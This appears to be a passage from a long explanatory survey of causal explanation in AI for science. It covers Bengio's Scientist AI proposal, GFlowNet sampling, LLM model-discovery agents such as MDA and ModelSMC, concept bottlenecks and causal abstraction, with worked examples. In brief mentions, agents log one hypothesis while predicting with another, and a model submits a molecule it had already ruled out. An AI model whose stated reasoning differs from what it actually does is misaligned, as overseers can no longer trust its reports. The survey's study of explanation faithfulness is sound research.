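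The laboratory now plans to test an acidic catalyst with narrow pores. The acidity theory gives it a 0.9 chance of working and the pore theory gives it 0.1. The inference machine's answer should be

(8/9 × 0.9) + (1/9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

| Theory | Length | Weight before the test | Chance of success | Weight after a success | Weight after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acidity | 10 bits | 8/9 (89%) | 0.9 | 72/73 (99%) | 8/17 (47%) |
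| Pore width | 13 bits | 1/9 (11%) | 0.1 | 1/73 (1%) | 9/17 (53%) |

A system that used only the best theory would have answered 0.9. Bengio and colleagues prefer the average because it keeps the system from being overconfident when several theories fit. Averaging also means that a good explanation has to show both theories and their weights, because a reader who saw only the acidity theory would not understand why the answer was 0.81.

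The eight-to-one preference for acidity comes entirely from the length of the theories, because the data don't favor either one. Length depends on the language the theories are written in. If that language had a short term for pore width that made the pore-width theory three bits shorter, the theories would have equal weights and the answer would be 0.5. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open. A transparent answer would therefore have to include the prior as well as the theories.

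### Sampling theories with GFlowNets

There are too many possible theories to list them all and add up their weights. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without feedback loops, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose to sample theories with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score. For a causal graph, each step could add one arrow, and the score would be the prior times the likelihood.

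Suppose there are only three theories, with scores of 8, 1 and 3, and the theories that score 8 and 1 begin with the same statement. A perfectly trained GFlowNet writes that statement with probability 9/12, because the scores of the theories that begin with it add up to 9 out of a total of 12. It then completes the higher-scoring theory with probability 8/9, so it produces that theory with probability 9/12 × 8/9 = 8/12, which is the theory's share of the total score. The network learns these branching probabilities from the scores of the theories it tries, so nobody has to calculate the total in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the score, could settle on the theory that scores 8 and never produce the others.

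Tristan Deleu and colleagues have used such methods to generate causal models and sample them approximately according to their Bayesian weights. Bengio and colleagues say researchers had tried this only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to generate. Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues also used a GFlowNet objective to fine-tune language models, treating the chain of thought as the hidden object to sample. Neither result shows that the method could cover science in general.

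A GFlowNet can also miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare its training to a visually impaired person searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. If the network never found the pore theory, the system would answer 0.9 instead of 0.81, and its explanation would not show that an alternative was missing. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the network every theory that scientists have already proposed. This would keep it from overlooking a known rival, but it could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

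### "Someone wrote X" and "X is true"

Most of what people know about causes comes from text, and text contains false claims. The 2025 proposal deals with this by treating the truth of a claim as one possible cause of someone's writing it, alongside others such as the author's intentions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this idea into a format for the training data. Every record must be one of two kinds:

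- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that a particular person or organisation said something, with the source, place and time.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of a claim that average global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data would record who made the claim and in what context. The system would treat the claim's truth as a separate, unobserved variable and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

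Suppose the claim that a supplement prevents colds has a 50% chance of being true, and a health website would publish it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, seeing the article raises the probability to 2/3. If fifty other sites then copy the article without checking it, the probability should stay at 2/3, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. A system that counted the copies as independent evidence would become almost certain of the claim. DEMOCRITUS, which collects its causal claims from a language model, has this weakness.

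Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to be useful in explaining text because one fact can account for many claims. If a compound has some property, that explains why chemists in different countries all report it. But a popular myth can also account for many claims. To tell the two apart, the system would need measurements or signs that the writers copied one another. Bengio and colleagues treat the central role of facts in explaining text as an assumption that needs testing.

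The paper also specifies what the sorting of records must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Its example of a verified fact, that the Earth orbits the Sun, is an extremely well supported conclusion, not a direct measurement, so someone has to decide which conclusions count as facts. The system would also treat a fabricated measurement as true if it entered the data as an observation. Bengio and colleagues would handle such errors with quality checks and a more cautious system.

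### An explanation with probabilities

In the 2026 paper, a network called the Predictor answers questions. Another network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might be relevant to a question and can arrange them as a chain or a causal graph. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how the answer depends on it. The system averages over several sets of statements and can show them to the user. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes this arrangement as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator".

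If the question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. The Predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true, even in subjects where the data contain few direct measurements.

Suppose someone asks whether withdrawing the hospital's drug would lower the recovery rate. The Explainer proposes the statement "doctors give the drug mainly to severely ill patients". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.8. It puts the chance that withdrawal would lower recovery at 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. The answer is then

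(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76

A doctor can question each of these numbers. Someone who thought the statement was only 50% likely would get 0.55, and someone who knew it was true would get 0.9. With an ordinary chain of thought, a reader can rarely work out this exactly how the answer would change if one of the reasons were wrong. But the trace doesn't show where the 0.9 and the 0.2 come from. The doctor can ask for further statements that support them, but the probabilities of those statements will also come from a neural network.

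### Short theories can be hard to read

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to produce readable ones. Scientific laws describe many observations in few words, and people can understand them. A theory that listed the parameters of a neural network would take so many bits that the world model would use it only as a last resort. They also expect theories to divide a subject into mechanisms that each involve only a few variables.

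This is a reasonable expectation for many subjects, but a short description isn't always readable. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the text it encodes, but nobody can read it. The formula F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which a search extracted from Vafa and colleagues' orbit network, is about as short as Newton's law but explains nothing about gravity. Defining a new quantity that matches no human concept can also make a theory shorter. The proposal requires theories to be in natural or formal language, which helps, but many definitions in plain English are hard to understand. Even a reader who understands a theory may not see its consequences, just as someone who knows the rules of Go may not see why a particular move is strong.

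Some subjects may have no theory that is both short and accurate. The largest expert graph in Kumar and colleagues' tests had 186 variables. Bengio and colleagues point out that limited computing power favors approximate theories, such as the rules of chemistry instead of the equations of quantum physics. Approximate theories are easier to use but hold in fewer situations, so a good explanation would also have to cover where its theory stops working.

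Averaging causes a further problem. Suppose one 10-bit theory fits the data, and so do 1,024 different theories of 20 bits each. Each long theory has 1/1,024 of the short one's weight, so together they weigh as much as it does. Half of the answer then comes from theories that each have less than 0.05% of the total weight. A summary of the leading theory would be readable but would leave out half of what determined the answer.

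### Does the stated theory produce the answer?

Ideally, the system's answer would be an average over the theories, but calculating this exactly is usually impossible. To work out the chance that it rained given that the grass is wet, the system would have to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause, in every combination. The inference machine, a neural network, therefore approximates the answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that its answers will "generally remain uninterpretable", and compare it to a physicist who knows the laws of fluids but judges by intuition how water will flow. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, though the researchers don't expect a full interpretation to be easy.

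The theories may therefore influence an answer only through training, by supplying the simulated examples the network learned from, as simulated systems did for Do-PFN. If the network learned imperfectly, its answer may contradict the theories. A user who asks for the leading theory would get a readable and perhaps correct account, but not a record of how the network reached its answer. If the system instead ran the theory as a program, the theory would show how the system reached its answer.

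The Explainer narrows the gap, because the probabilities of its statements enter the calculation of the answer. These probabilities can also be used to check the explanation. In the hospital example, they imply an answer of 0.76. If the Predictor answered 0.95 to the same question without the Explainer, the stated reason would not account for that answer. Training penalises such inconsistencies, so Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion would raise the training loss.

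Consistency is weaker than faithfulness. A network could arrive at 0.76 for some other reason and then produce 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, which give the same result. This would be harder to do over many questions, because the 0.8 also has to fit the system's other statements about how doctors prescribe. But the Predictor still reads the whole question when it estimates the 0.9 and the 0.2. A professor's opinion in the question could change those numbers without appearing in any statement, just as hints change ordinary models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

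Researchers could test for this by forcing a stated reason to be false and checking whether the answer changes as the trace implies. They could also add a hint to the question and check whether the conditional probabilities change while the statements stay the same.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in the 2026 paper. They say that the network could hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and that their arguments don't rule out deductions that stay in the hidden layers. Their main theorem gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated errors. They say this result doesn't depend on revealing everything the model knows, so it isn't evidence that the explanations are complete.

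### Learning causes without acting

One objection is that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, and the causal hierarchy theorem supports it. In the earlier example of X and Y, observations can't distinguish the two theories, so their weights would depend only on how many bits each one takes to write.

Under the proposal, someone still has to act, but it needn't be the AI. The training data would include medical studies and repeated experimental measurements, so the system could learn from other people's experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues argued language models can. Because the proposal separates claims from facts, the system would treat a paper that reports an experiment as a communication act and have to consider whether the experiment took place as described. The original measurements could enter as factual observations.

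Where nobody has done the right experiment, the system could propose one. Bengio and colleagues would have it look for experiments with high information gain, meaning that the results are expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. Another network would learn to estimate this gain from simulated cases, each made in three steps:

1. Sample a possible experiment.
2. Sample a theory according to its current weight.
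3. Sample an outcome of the experiment, assuming that the theory is true.

In the catalyst example, the weights of 8/9 and 1/9 leave about 0.50 bits of uncertainty about which theory is right. Testing the acidic catalyst with narrow pores would remove 0.23 bits on average. Testing another acidic catalyst with wide pores would remove none, because both theories predict the same result. A GFlowNet would then generate experiments, favouring those expected to remove more uncertainty, and people would carry them out or simulate them.

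This answers the objection wherever people can run the experiment. It helps less with a question such as what ended the Indus Valley civilisation, where nobody can intervene and the answer may depend heavily on the prior. The 2026 paper assumes that the data become more informative about the true causal model as they grow. If they don't, extra computing power only brings the Predictor closer to a set of weights that doesn't settle on one causal model. The Predictor also trains on a fixed data set, so anything learned from its own proposals has to wait for a later round of training.

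### Evidence up to December 2026

The case for Scientist AI's explanations is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper reports no experiments in its main text and leaves empirical validation to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and reports that the team has proposed experiments to test them. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional magazine article, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems, so they may reveal little about scientific explanation.

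LawZero eventually plans to train the Predictor from scratch so that it doesn't inherit a language model's tendency to imitate people. For an earlier test, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on the sorted data to compare the new training with the old. They also propose asking about the same claim as a fact and as something someone said, to see whether the system distinguishes them. Other tests would check that its probabilities stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and that they are consistent when statements contradict each other. These tests would show whether the system understands its own statements, which its explanations require, but not whether those statements produced its answers.

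Parts of the Bayesian approach can be tested on existing language models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) argues that current AI systems for science judge hypotheses by rules of thumb or experimental scores, and don't keep probabilities for competing hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol, in which GPT-5.5 records a probability for each hypothesis, is a partial exception. *From Prompts to Posteriors* proposes to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent enough that it would never accept a set of bets guaranteed to lose overall, how far they are from the correct Bayesian answer, and whether the errors lead the model to choose worse experiments. In the catalyst example, a model would pass the second test if it lowered the probability of the acidity theory from 89% to 47% after a failure. Giving up the theory entirely would be an overreaction, and still considering it the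 more likely explanation would give the result too little weight.

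## Can a stated causal explanation be the computation behind the prediction?

A stated causal explanation can be the computation behind a prediction if the system calculates the prediction from the explanation. Suppose a language model writes an equation for how a drug affects recovery, and a computer then uses that equation to calculate the recovery rate. The equation both explains and produces the prediction. Scientist AI wouldn't generally work this way, because a neural network would approximate its answers. CausaLab's agents didn't either, since they could log one hypothesis and predict with another.

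Using a stated explanation to compute the prediction makes the explanation faithful, but it may still be incorrect, and doing so doesn't show why the language model proposed it. For some subjects, nobody can write a usable equation, so researchers can let a neural network make the prediction and either force it to work through named variables or test whether its activations behave like the steps of a stated algorithm.

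### From DENDRAL to the Model Discovery Agent

DENDRAL was one of the first AI systems to produce a scientific result, and a chemist could inspect every rule it applied. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed it in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. As Ríos-García and colleagues recount, it generated candidate structures, compared each with the spectrum and eliminated those that failed. In the trace described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted a molecule that it had already ruled out. DENDRAL couldn't do this, because the eliminations it recorded were the ones that produced its answer.

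DENDRAL depended on people to write its rules. A language model can propose equations for many subjects, and Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives it only that job. His agent, MDA, studies a simulated system in five steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Luna proposes several models of the system, each consisting of equations with unknown constants.
2. A numerical program fits the constants to the data so far and gives each model a weight.
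3. The agent runs an experiment on which the heavily weighted models disagree.
4. If the best model fits badly, GPT-5.6 Luna proposes more.
5. The agent predicts the results of new experiments by running the fitted equations.

In the chemistry tests, the weight of a model is

weight ∝ L ÷ n^(k/2)

where L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting constants, n is the number of measurements and k is the number of constants. With 25 measurements, an extra constant has to make the data at least five times as probable, or the simpler model keeps the higher weight.

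The chemistry benchmark has 57 simulated reactions, whose rates can depend on seven quantities, such as temperature, acidity and the concentration of an inhibitor. MDA started with three measurements and chose 22 more. It predicted new rates more accurately from few experiments than an earlier discovery agent. It also beat GPT-5.6 Luna when that language model predicted the rates directly from the data, but this comparison isn't matched for computing power, because MDA also does a lot of numerical fitting.

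A second benchmark simulates 30 patients with diabetes. MDA received only glucose and insulin readings, and after six episodes it predicted each patient's response to new combinations of meals and insulin doses. It again did better than direct prediction and two standard statistical methods. For one patient, it built a model with six hidden variables, including insulin's lingering effect and a delay in the glucose sensor. The simulator has thirteen, so this model is at best a simplified account of the mechanism.

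In the chemistry tests, MDA predicts with only the highest-weighted model, so a reader can see the whole computation in one formula. On a third benchmark, which simulates neurons, it averages over many models, as Scientist AI ideally would over theories, so a reader would need to see more than one formula.

### Rebuilding part of a kidney simulator

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to real measurements. Its algorithm, ModelSMC, keeps a population of simulators written as computer programs, each weighted by how probable it makes the data. It repeatedly drops programs with little weight, has a language model revise some of the others, and reweights them all. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026) is also about the work of two team members, Jakob Macke and Daniel Gedon.

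In one test, the researchers took a published simulator of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced its treatment of the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to restore the missing part from measurements at five time points under each of four diets. It gave nearly all the weight to a narrow family of formulas similar to the original, and simulations from these formulas closely matched the measurements.

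Wahl and colleagues infer from the lack of competing formulas that the data rule out broad classes of hypotheses. But ModelSMC can weigh only the programs the language model writes. The original simulator appeared in 2022, so the language model may have written similar formulas because its training data included that simulator. The original aldosterone formula was also an empirical fit, so recovering it doesn't confirm anything about the underlying biology.

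The second test started from ten recordings of real neurons and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard account of how ion channels produce a neuron's electrical spikes. Programs with high weight consistently added a slow potassium current, usually with a second channel. Several second channels explained the recordings about equally well. An accurate explanation would therefore include both that the slow current is well supported and that the data don't show which channel accompanies it.

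The main argument for keeping a population of programs is that it shows such alternatives. A version that refined one program at a time had a better median fit on all three tasks the researchers tried, although they describe the results as comparable. That version would have produced only one neuron model, without showing that others fit as well.

### Programs that predict well for the wrong reasons

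Fitting the data closely doesn't make a program's mechanism true. Suppose a weight on a spring starts at rest at x = 1 and then moves as x = cos t. Let v be its velocity. Two laws reproduce this motion exactly:

acceleration = −x
acceleration = −x(x² + v²)

The two laws agree because x² + v² = cos² t + sin² t = 1 throughout the motion. If someone releases the weight from x = 2, the first law gives an initial acceleration of −2 and the second gives −8. A program that ran either law and stated it would be completely faithful, but at most one law can be right about the spring. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) proves that when the data consist of a limited number of a system's paths, this kind of ambiguity can arise whenever the system isn't chaotic. A chaotic system is easier to identify because its motion determines its equations.

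*Successful automatic model discovery can produce false mechanisms* is the title of a July 2026 paper by Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson, and Murphy's chemistry tests contain clear examples of such mechanisms. In these tests, a law passes if its error on new experiments is below 0.05. For one reaction, MDA's leading law after 15 measurements was the true formula multiplied by extra factors for a second reactant, the product and acidity. None of these affects the real rate, yet the law passed with an error of 0.033. A chemist who read the formula would wrongly conclude that acidity affects the rate.

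On another reaction, the true law was

rate = k × E × C^α

where E is the amount of enzyme and C is the concentration of the substance it acts on. The rival agent's law also contained temperature, raised to the power 0.275. It passed with an error of 0.018, probably because the mistake is almost invisible: heating the reaction from 300 to 310 kelvin would change the predicted rate by only 0.9%. MDA's own law for this reaction was wrong in a more serious way. It levelled off at high concentrations, where the true rate keeps rising, and it failed with an error of 0.115.

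Murphy deliberately scores predictions instead of recovery of the true mechanism, arguing that different hidden mechanisms can predict similar results for interventions. That is reasonable if the goal is only to choose a dose, but an explanation also needs a test of whether each part of the formula is real. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), which tests a similar system with Claude Opus 5.5, therefore scores two kinds of success separately. "Strict recovery" requires the true form, while "containment" also accepts a more general formula that includes the true one as a special case. MDA's law with the three extra factors would count as containment if setting its constants to certain values could remove those factors.

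False parts also appear in laws that language models fit to real data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max found a law for how gold nuclei capture neutrons that fit better than those of the other thirteen models. But the law included a second resonance, a peak in the capture rate, near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data. Because the law is explicit, an evaluator could find the invented peak and give the law a validity score of zero. Finding such an error would be much harder in a neural network that fit equally well.

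Choosing experiments carefully can remove some false mechanisms. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the paper on the rival chemistry agent, describes a case where the hidden law combined a restoring force with nonlinear damping. A standard equation search fitted the measurements by adding an unnecessary sine wave, and language models working alone gave the textbook law without the damping. The paper's agent chose experiments that distinguished between the candidate laws and recovered both terms, with a coefficient of 0.4915 where the true value was 1/2. The case was selected as an illustration, and the same agent invented the temperature effect in Murphy's tests.

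### The reasons for proposing a program

A reader of one of these programs can see how it turns inputs into a prediction, but not why the language model wrote the program that way. If a chemist's instructions mentioned that a professor suspects acidity, the model might add an acidity factor to the formula for that reason. A reader would see the factor but would find the professor's influence as hard to detect as it was in the hint tests.

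If a hypothesis is tested against data, its origin arguably doesn't matter. Scientists have had good ideas for bad reasons, and the fitting program weighs an acidity factor in the same way whoever suggested it. But this argument doesn't cover the hypotheses that the model never proposes, and their absence affects how convincing the best-performing hypothesis looks. In the kidney test, for example, the weights don't show whether rival mechanisms were tested and failed or were never proposed.

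Language models seem to favour what they have read. In one simulated experiment on how solutions absorb light, from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, all fourteen models recovered the published formula and none found the full hidden law. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) argues that automated discovery moves a scientist's assumptions into the language model's sense of which mechanisms are physically sensible and into the method that scores them, both of which are hard to inspect. In ModelSMC, the scoring relies on TabPFN, itself an opaque network. The user can run the chosen program and read every line, but opaque systems proposed it and helped to select it.

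### Predictions that pass through named variables

Nobody knows how to write a short program that reads an X-ray, so a concept bottleneck model uses a neural network for the reading but limits what the network can pass to the next stage. In a 2020 version, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues used a network to estimate features of a knee X-ray that radiologists recognise, such as bone spurs. A second stage predicted the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A radiologist who disagreed with the bone spur estimate could correct it and see how the prediction changed.

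A causal concept bottleneck also arranges the variables in a graph. In the earlier example, exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test. An ordinary bottleneck might estimate exposure and infection separately from a patient's records, so changing one wouldn't affect the other. The causal version computes infection from exposure and the test result from infection. If a doctor sets exposure to "no", the predictions for both infection and the test change. If the doctor sets infection to "no", as a vaccine might, the test prediction changes while exposure stays the same.

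The model uses each variable in the graph to compute the next, so the graph describes a real part of the computation, but it can still be wrong about the disease. Giovanni De Felice and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build such graphs from data and background knowledge such as scientific papers, which can report correlations as causes. The first named variables are also still computed from the raw record by a neural network that nobody can easily read.

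The named variables can carry information beyond what they are named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose patients at one clinic tend to have worse arthritis, and the X-ray shows which clinic took it. The network could output a bone-spur probability of 0.90 for that clinic and 0.91 for every other clinic. The second stage could then predict severe arthritis at 0.90 and mild arthritis at 0.91. A radiologist would see nearly identical explanations for very different predictions, because the second decimal place encodes the clinic.

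Rounding each value to yes or no removes this code. But ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so the network could still encode the clinic by giving the wrong value for a feature that hardly affects the prediction. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that bottleneck models encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious fixes don't fully work.

Researchers can look for leakage by replacing the network's values with an expert's. If the predictions get worse even though the values are now more accurate, the second stage was probably using information in the old values beyond their stated meaning. The test isn't conclusive, because the second stage may instead have adapted to the network's usual mistakes.

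### Swapping a number between two runs

Causal abstraction starts from an ordinary network and asks whether a stated algorithm describes how it works. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the approach for neural networks in 2021. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and someone claims that it computes (a + b) + c. According to the claim, some group of activations, H, holds the intermediate sum a + b. An interchange intervention tests this in four steps:

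1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record H. If the claim is right, H now represents 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, which would normally give 6.
3. During that second run, replace H with the recorded activations and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same replacement, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

A network that matches the algorithm outputs 12. Neither set of inputs adds up to 12, so this output is much better evidence than a correct sum. A single swap can still mislead, as the table shows. It lists the output for 1, 2, 3 after researchers insert H from either of two other runs.

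| What H holds | H from 4, 5, 6 | H from 4, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| The final total | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The second swap can distinguish a network that starts with a + b from one that starts with b + c, but the first can't, because 1 + 11 is also 12. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's.

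Unlike a probe, an interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the activations. It also tests a more precise claim than suppressing a feature does, because the algorithm specifies what the new output should be.

Geiger and colleagues showed in 2022 how to train a network to pass the test. Interchange intervention training minimises

loss = d(N(x), A(x)) + d(N(x; H ← H(x′)), A(x; S ← S(x′)))

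Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, S is its intermediate variable, x and x′ are two inputs, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. The arrows mean "replace with the value from the other run". The first term rewards correct sums. In the example, the second term measures how far the network's output after the swap is from 12, and training changes the weights to reduce that distance.

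To get 12, the network has to ignore the 1 and the 2, which are still in its input, and use the 9 from H. Training therefore discourages it from sending a and b to the output by a route that bypasses H. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers train and test on a sample of pairs, so the guarantee doesn't extend to unusual inputs. They also need to know the algorithm in advance, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to discover it.

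### When the mapping does the work

A network may spread the number 9 over thousands of activations, mixed with other information. Researchers therefore use a mapping to translate the activations into the algorithm's variables, make the swap, and translate the result back. Denis Sutter and colleagues pointed out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated this mapping can be. They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

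A mapping can supply a step that the network never performs. Suppose a network keeps a, b and c separate until it adds all three at the end, so it never computes a + b on its own. For the input 1, 2, 3, a mapping can turn the pair (1, 2) into its sum and difference, (3, −1). It then replaces the 3 with the 9 from the other run and converts (9, −1) back into the pair (4, 5). The network adds 4 + 5 + 3 and outputs 12. The network passes the test even though the mapping computed the intermediate sum.

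One could defend this match because a and b affect the answer only through their sum, but that defence doesn't work for a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues applied flexible mappings to language models with random weights, using the task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence about two people. The mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, which can't have reflected a learned algorithm because the models were untrained.

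Most researchers allow only linear mappings because they assume that networks store variables in a simple form. This rules out the most extreme cases, but not the one above, because sums and differences are linear. Sutter and colleagues argue that without some such assumption, there is no principled way to decide when a mapping is too complicated.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a wider version of this problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues report that several methods for explaining neural networks, including causal methods, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose testing an explanation against explicit alternatives. For causal abstraction, a researcher could apply the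 same kind of mapping to an untrained network and to rival algorithms, then report how much better the proposed match is.

In practice, choosing an explanation by its intervention-based score can also lead to the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automated methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a task, on fourteen tasks and obtained 1,680 outputs. Sometimes a circuit had a higher score on the usual faithfulness measure than another of the same size that did better on new prompts.

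### Accuracy, scale and what a reader can check

Using executable programs doesn't always reduce accuracy. Druga (2026), in *Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics*, had coding agents write and revise simulators until the simulators reproduced measurements. On 9 of 20 physical data sets, the system, AutoSim, had a lower median error at the end of the simulated period than the other methods tested that learn from data. At least one of those methods matched or beat it on the other 11. Wahl and colleagues didn't compare ModelSMC with black-box predictors, so their results don't show whether it is less accurate.

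The most accurate predictor may be the wrong choice for someone who wants an explanation. *NeuronDiscover* (2026) compared a neural operator, a network that learns how a whole system changes over time, with a hybrid that includes known mechanisms. The operator predicted the simulated neurons' behaviour best, but an agent that used it scored 0.10 lower on F1 than one that used the hybrid when judging which relations between parts of the system were real.

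The other two methods affect accuracy differently. A strict bottleneck loses accuracy whenever the named variables leave out something useful, and such omissions also make leakage more likely. De Felice and colleagues reported that their causal bottlenecks stayed about as accurate as standard models. Testing a finished network with interchange interventions can't make it less accurate, because the weights don't change. Training a network to pass these tests can even help, and it gave better results than the alternatives compared on the three tasks that Geiger and colleagues tried in 2022.

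Of the three methods, causal abstraction has worked on the largest networks, but only for simple questions. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, and found that two yes-or-no variables described how it decided whether a price lay within a given range. A scientific explanation may involve dozens of variables, and a researcher would need a candidate algorithm that covers them all. With concept bottlenecks, someone has to choose the variables and usually label many examples of each. ModelSMC can write simulators several hundred lines long, but it has to run each candidate many times, and a specialist needs a while to read a program of that length.

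Readers can check the most when the explanation is a program. Someone who doubts the acidity factor in MDA's law can delete it, rerun the program and compare both predictions with a new measurement. A causal foundation model such as Do-PFN has no formula to edit in this way. Druga audited three of AutoSim's programs by hand and could identify the physical terms and numerical methods in each. She also interviewed 13 scientists, who wanted to check that a program was physically plausible as well as accurate, track how it changed between versions, and test it on independent data.

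A reader can change a named variable in a bottleneck and see how the prediction changes, but has to trust that the variable is labeled correctly. Checking an explanation with causal abstraction requires access to the network's activations, or trust in a score that someone else calculated using a mapping they chose. Even a perfect score is evidence only about the network's computation. A network that compared the hospital's overall recovery rates could pass every interchange test for that algorithm and still be wrong about the drug.

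Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, propose building systems around reusable mechanisms from the start, so that the same parts make a prediction and explain it. Their "mechanistic world models" are a blueprint that draws on equation discovery, modular networks and interpretability research. Murphy uses their term for MDA's equations, which are a small working example.
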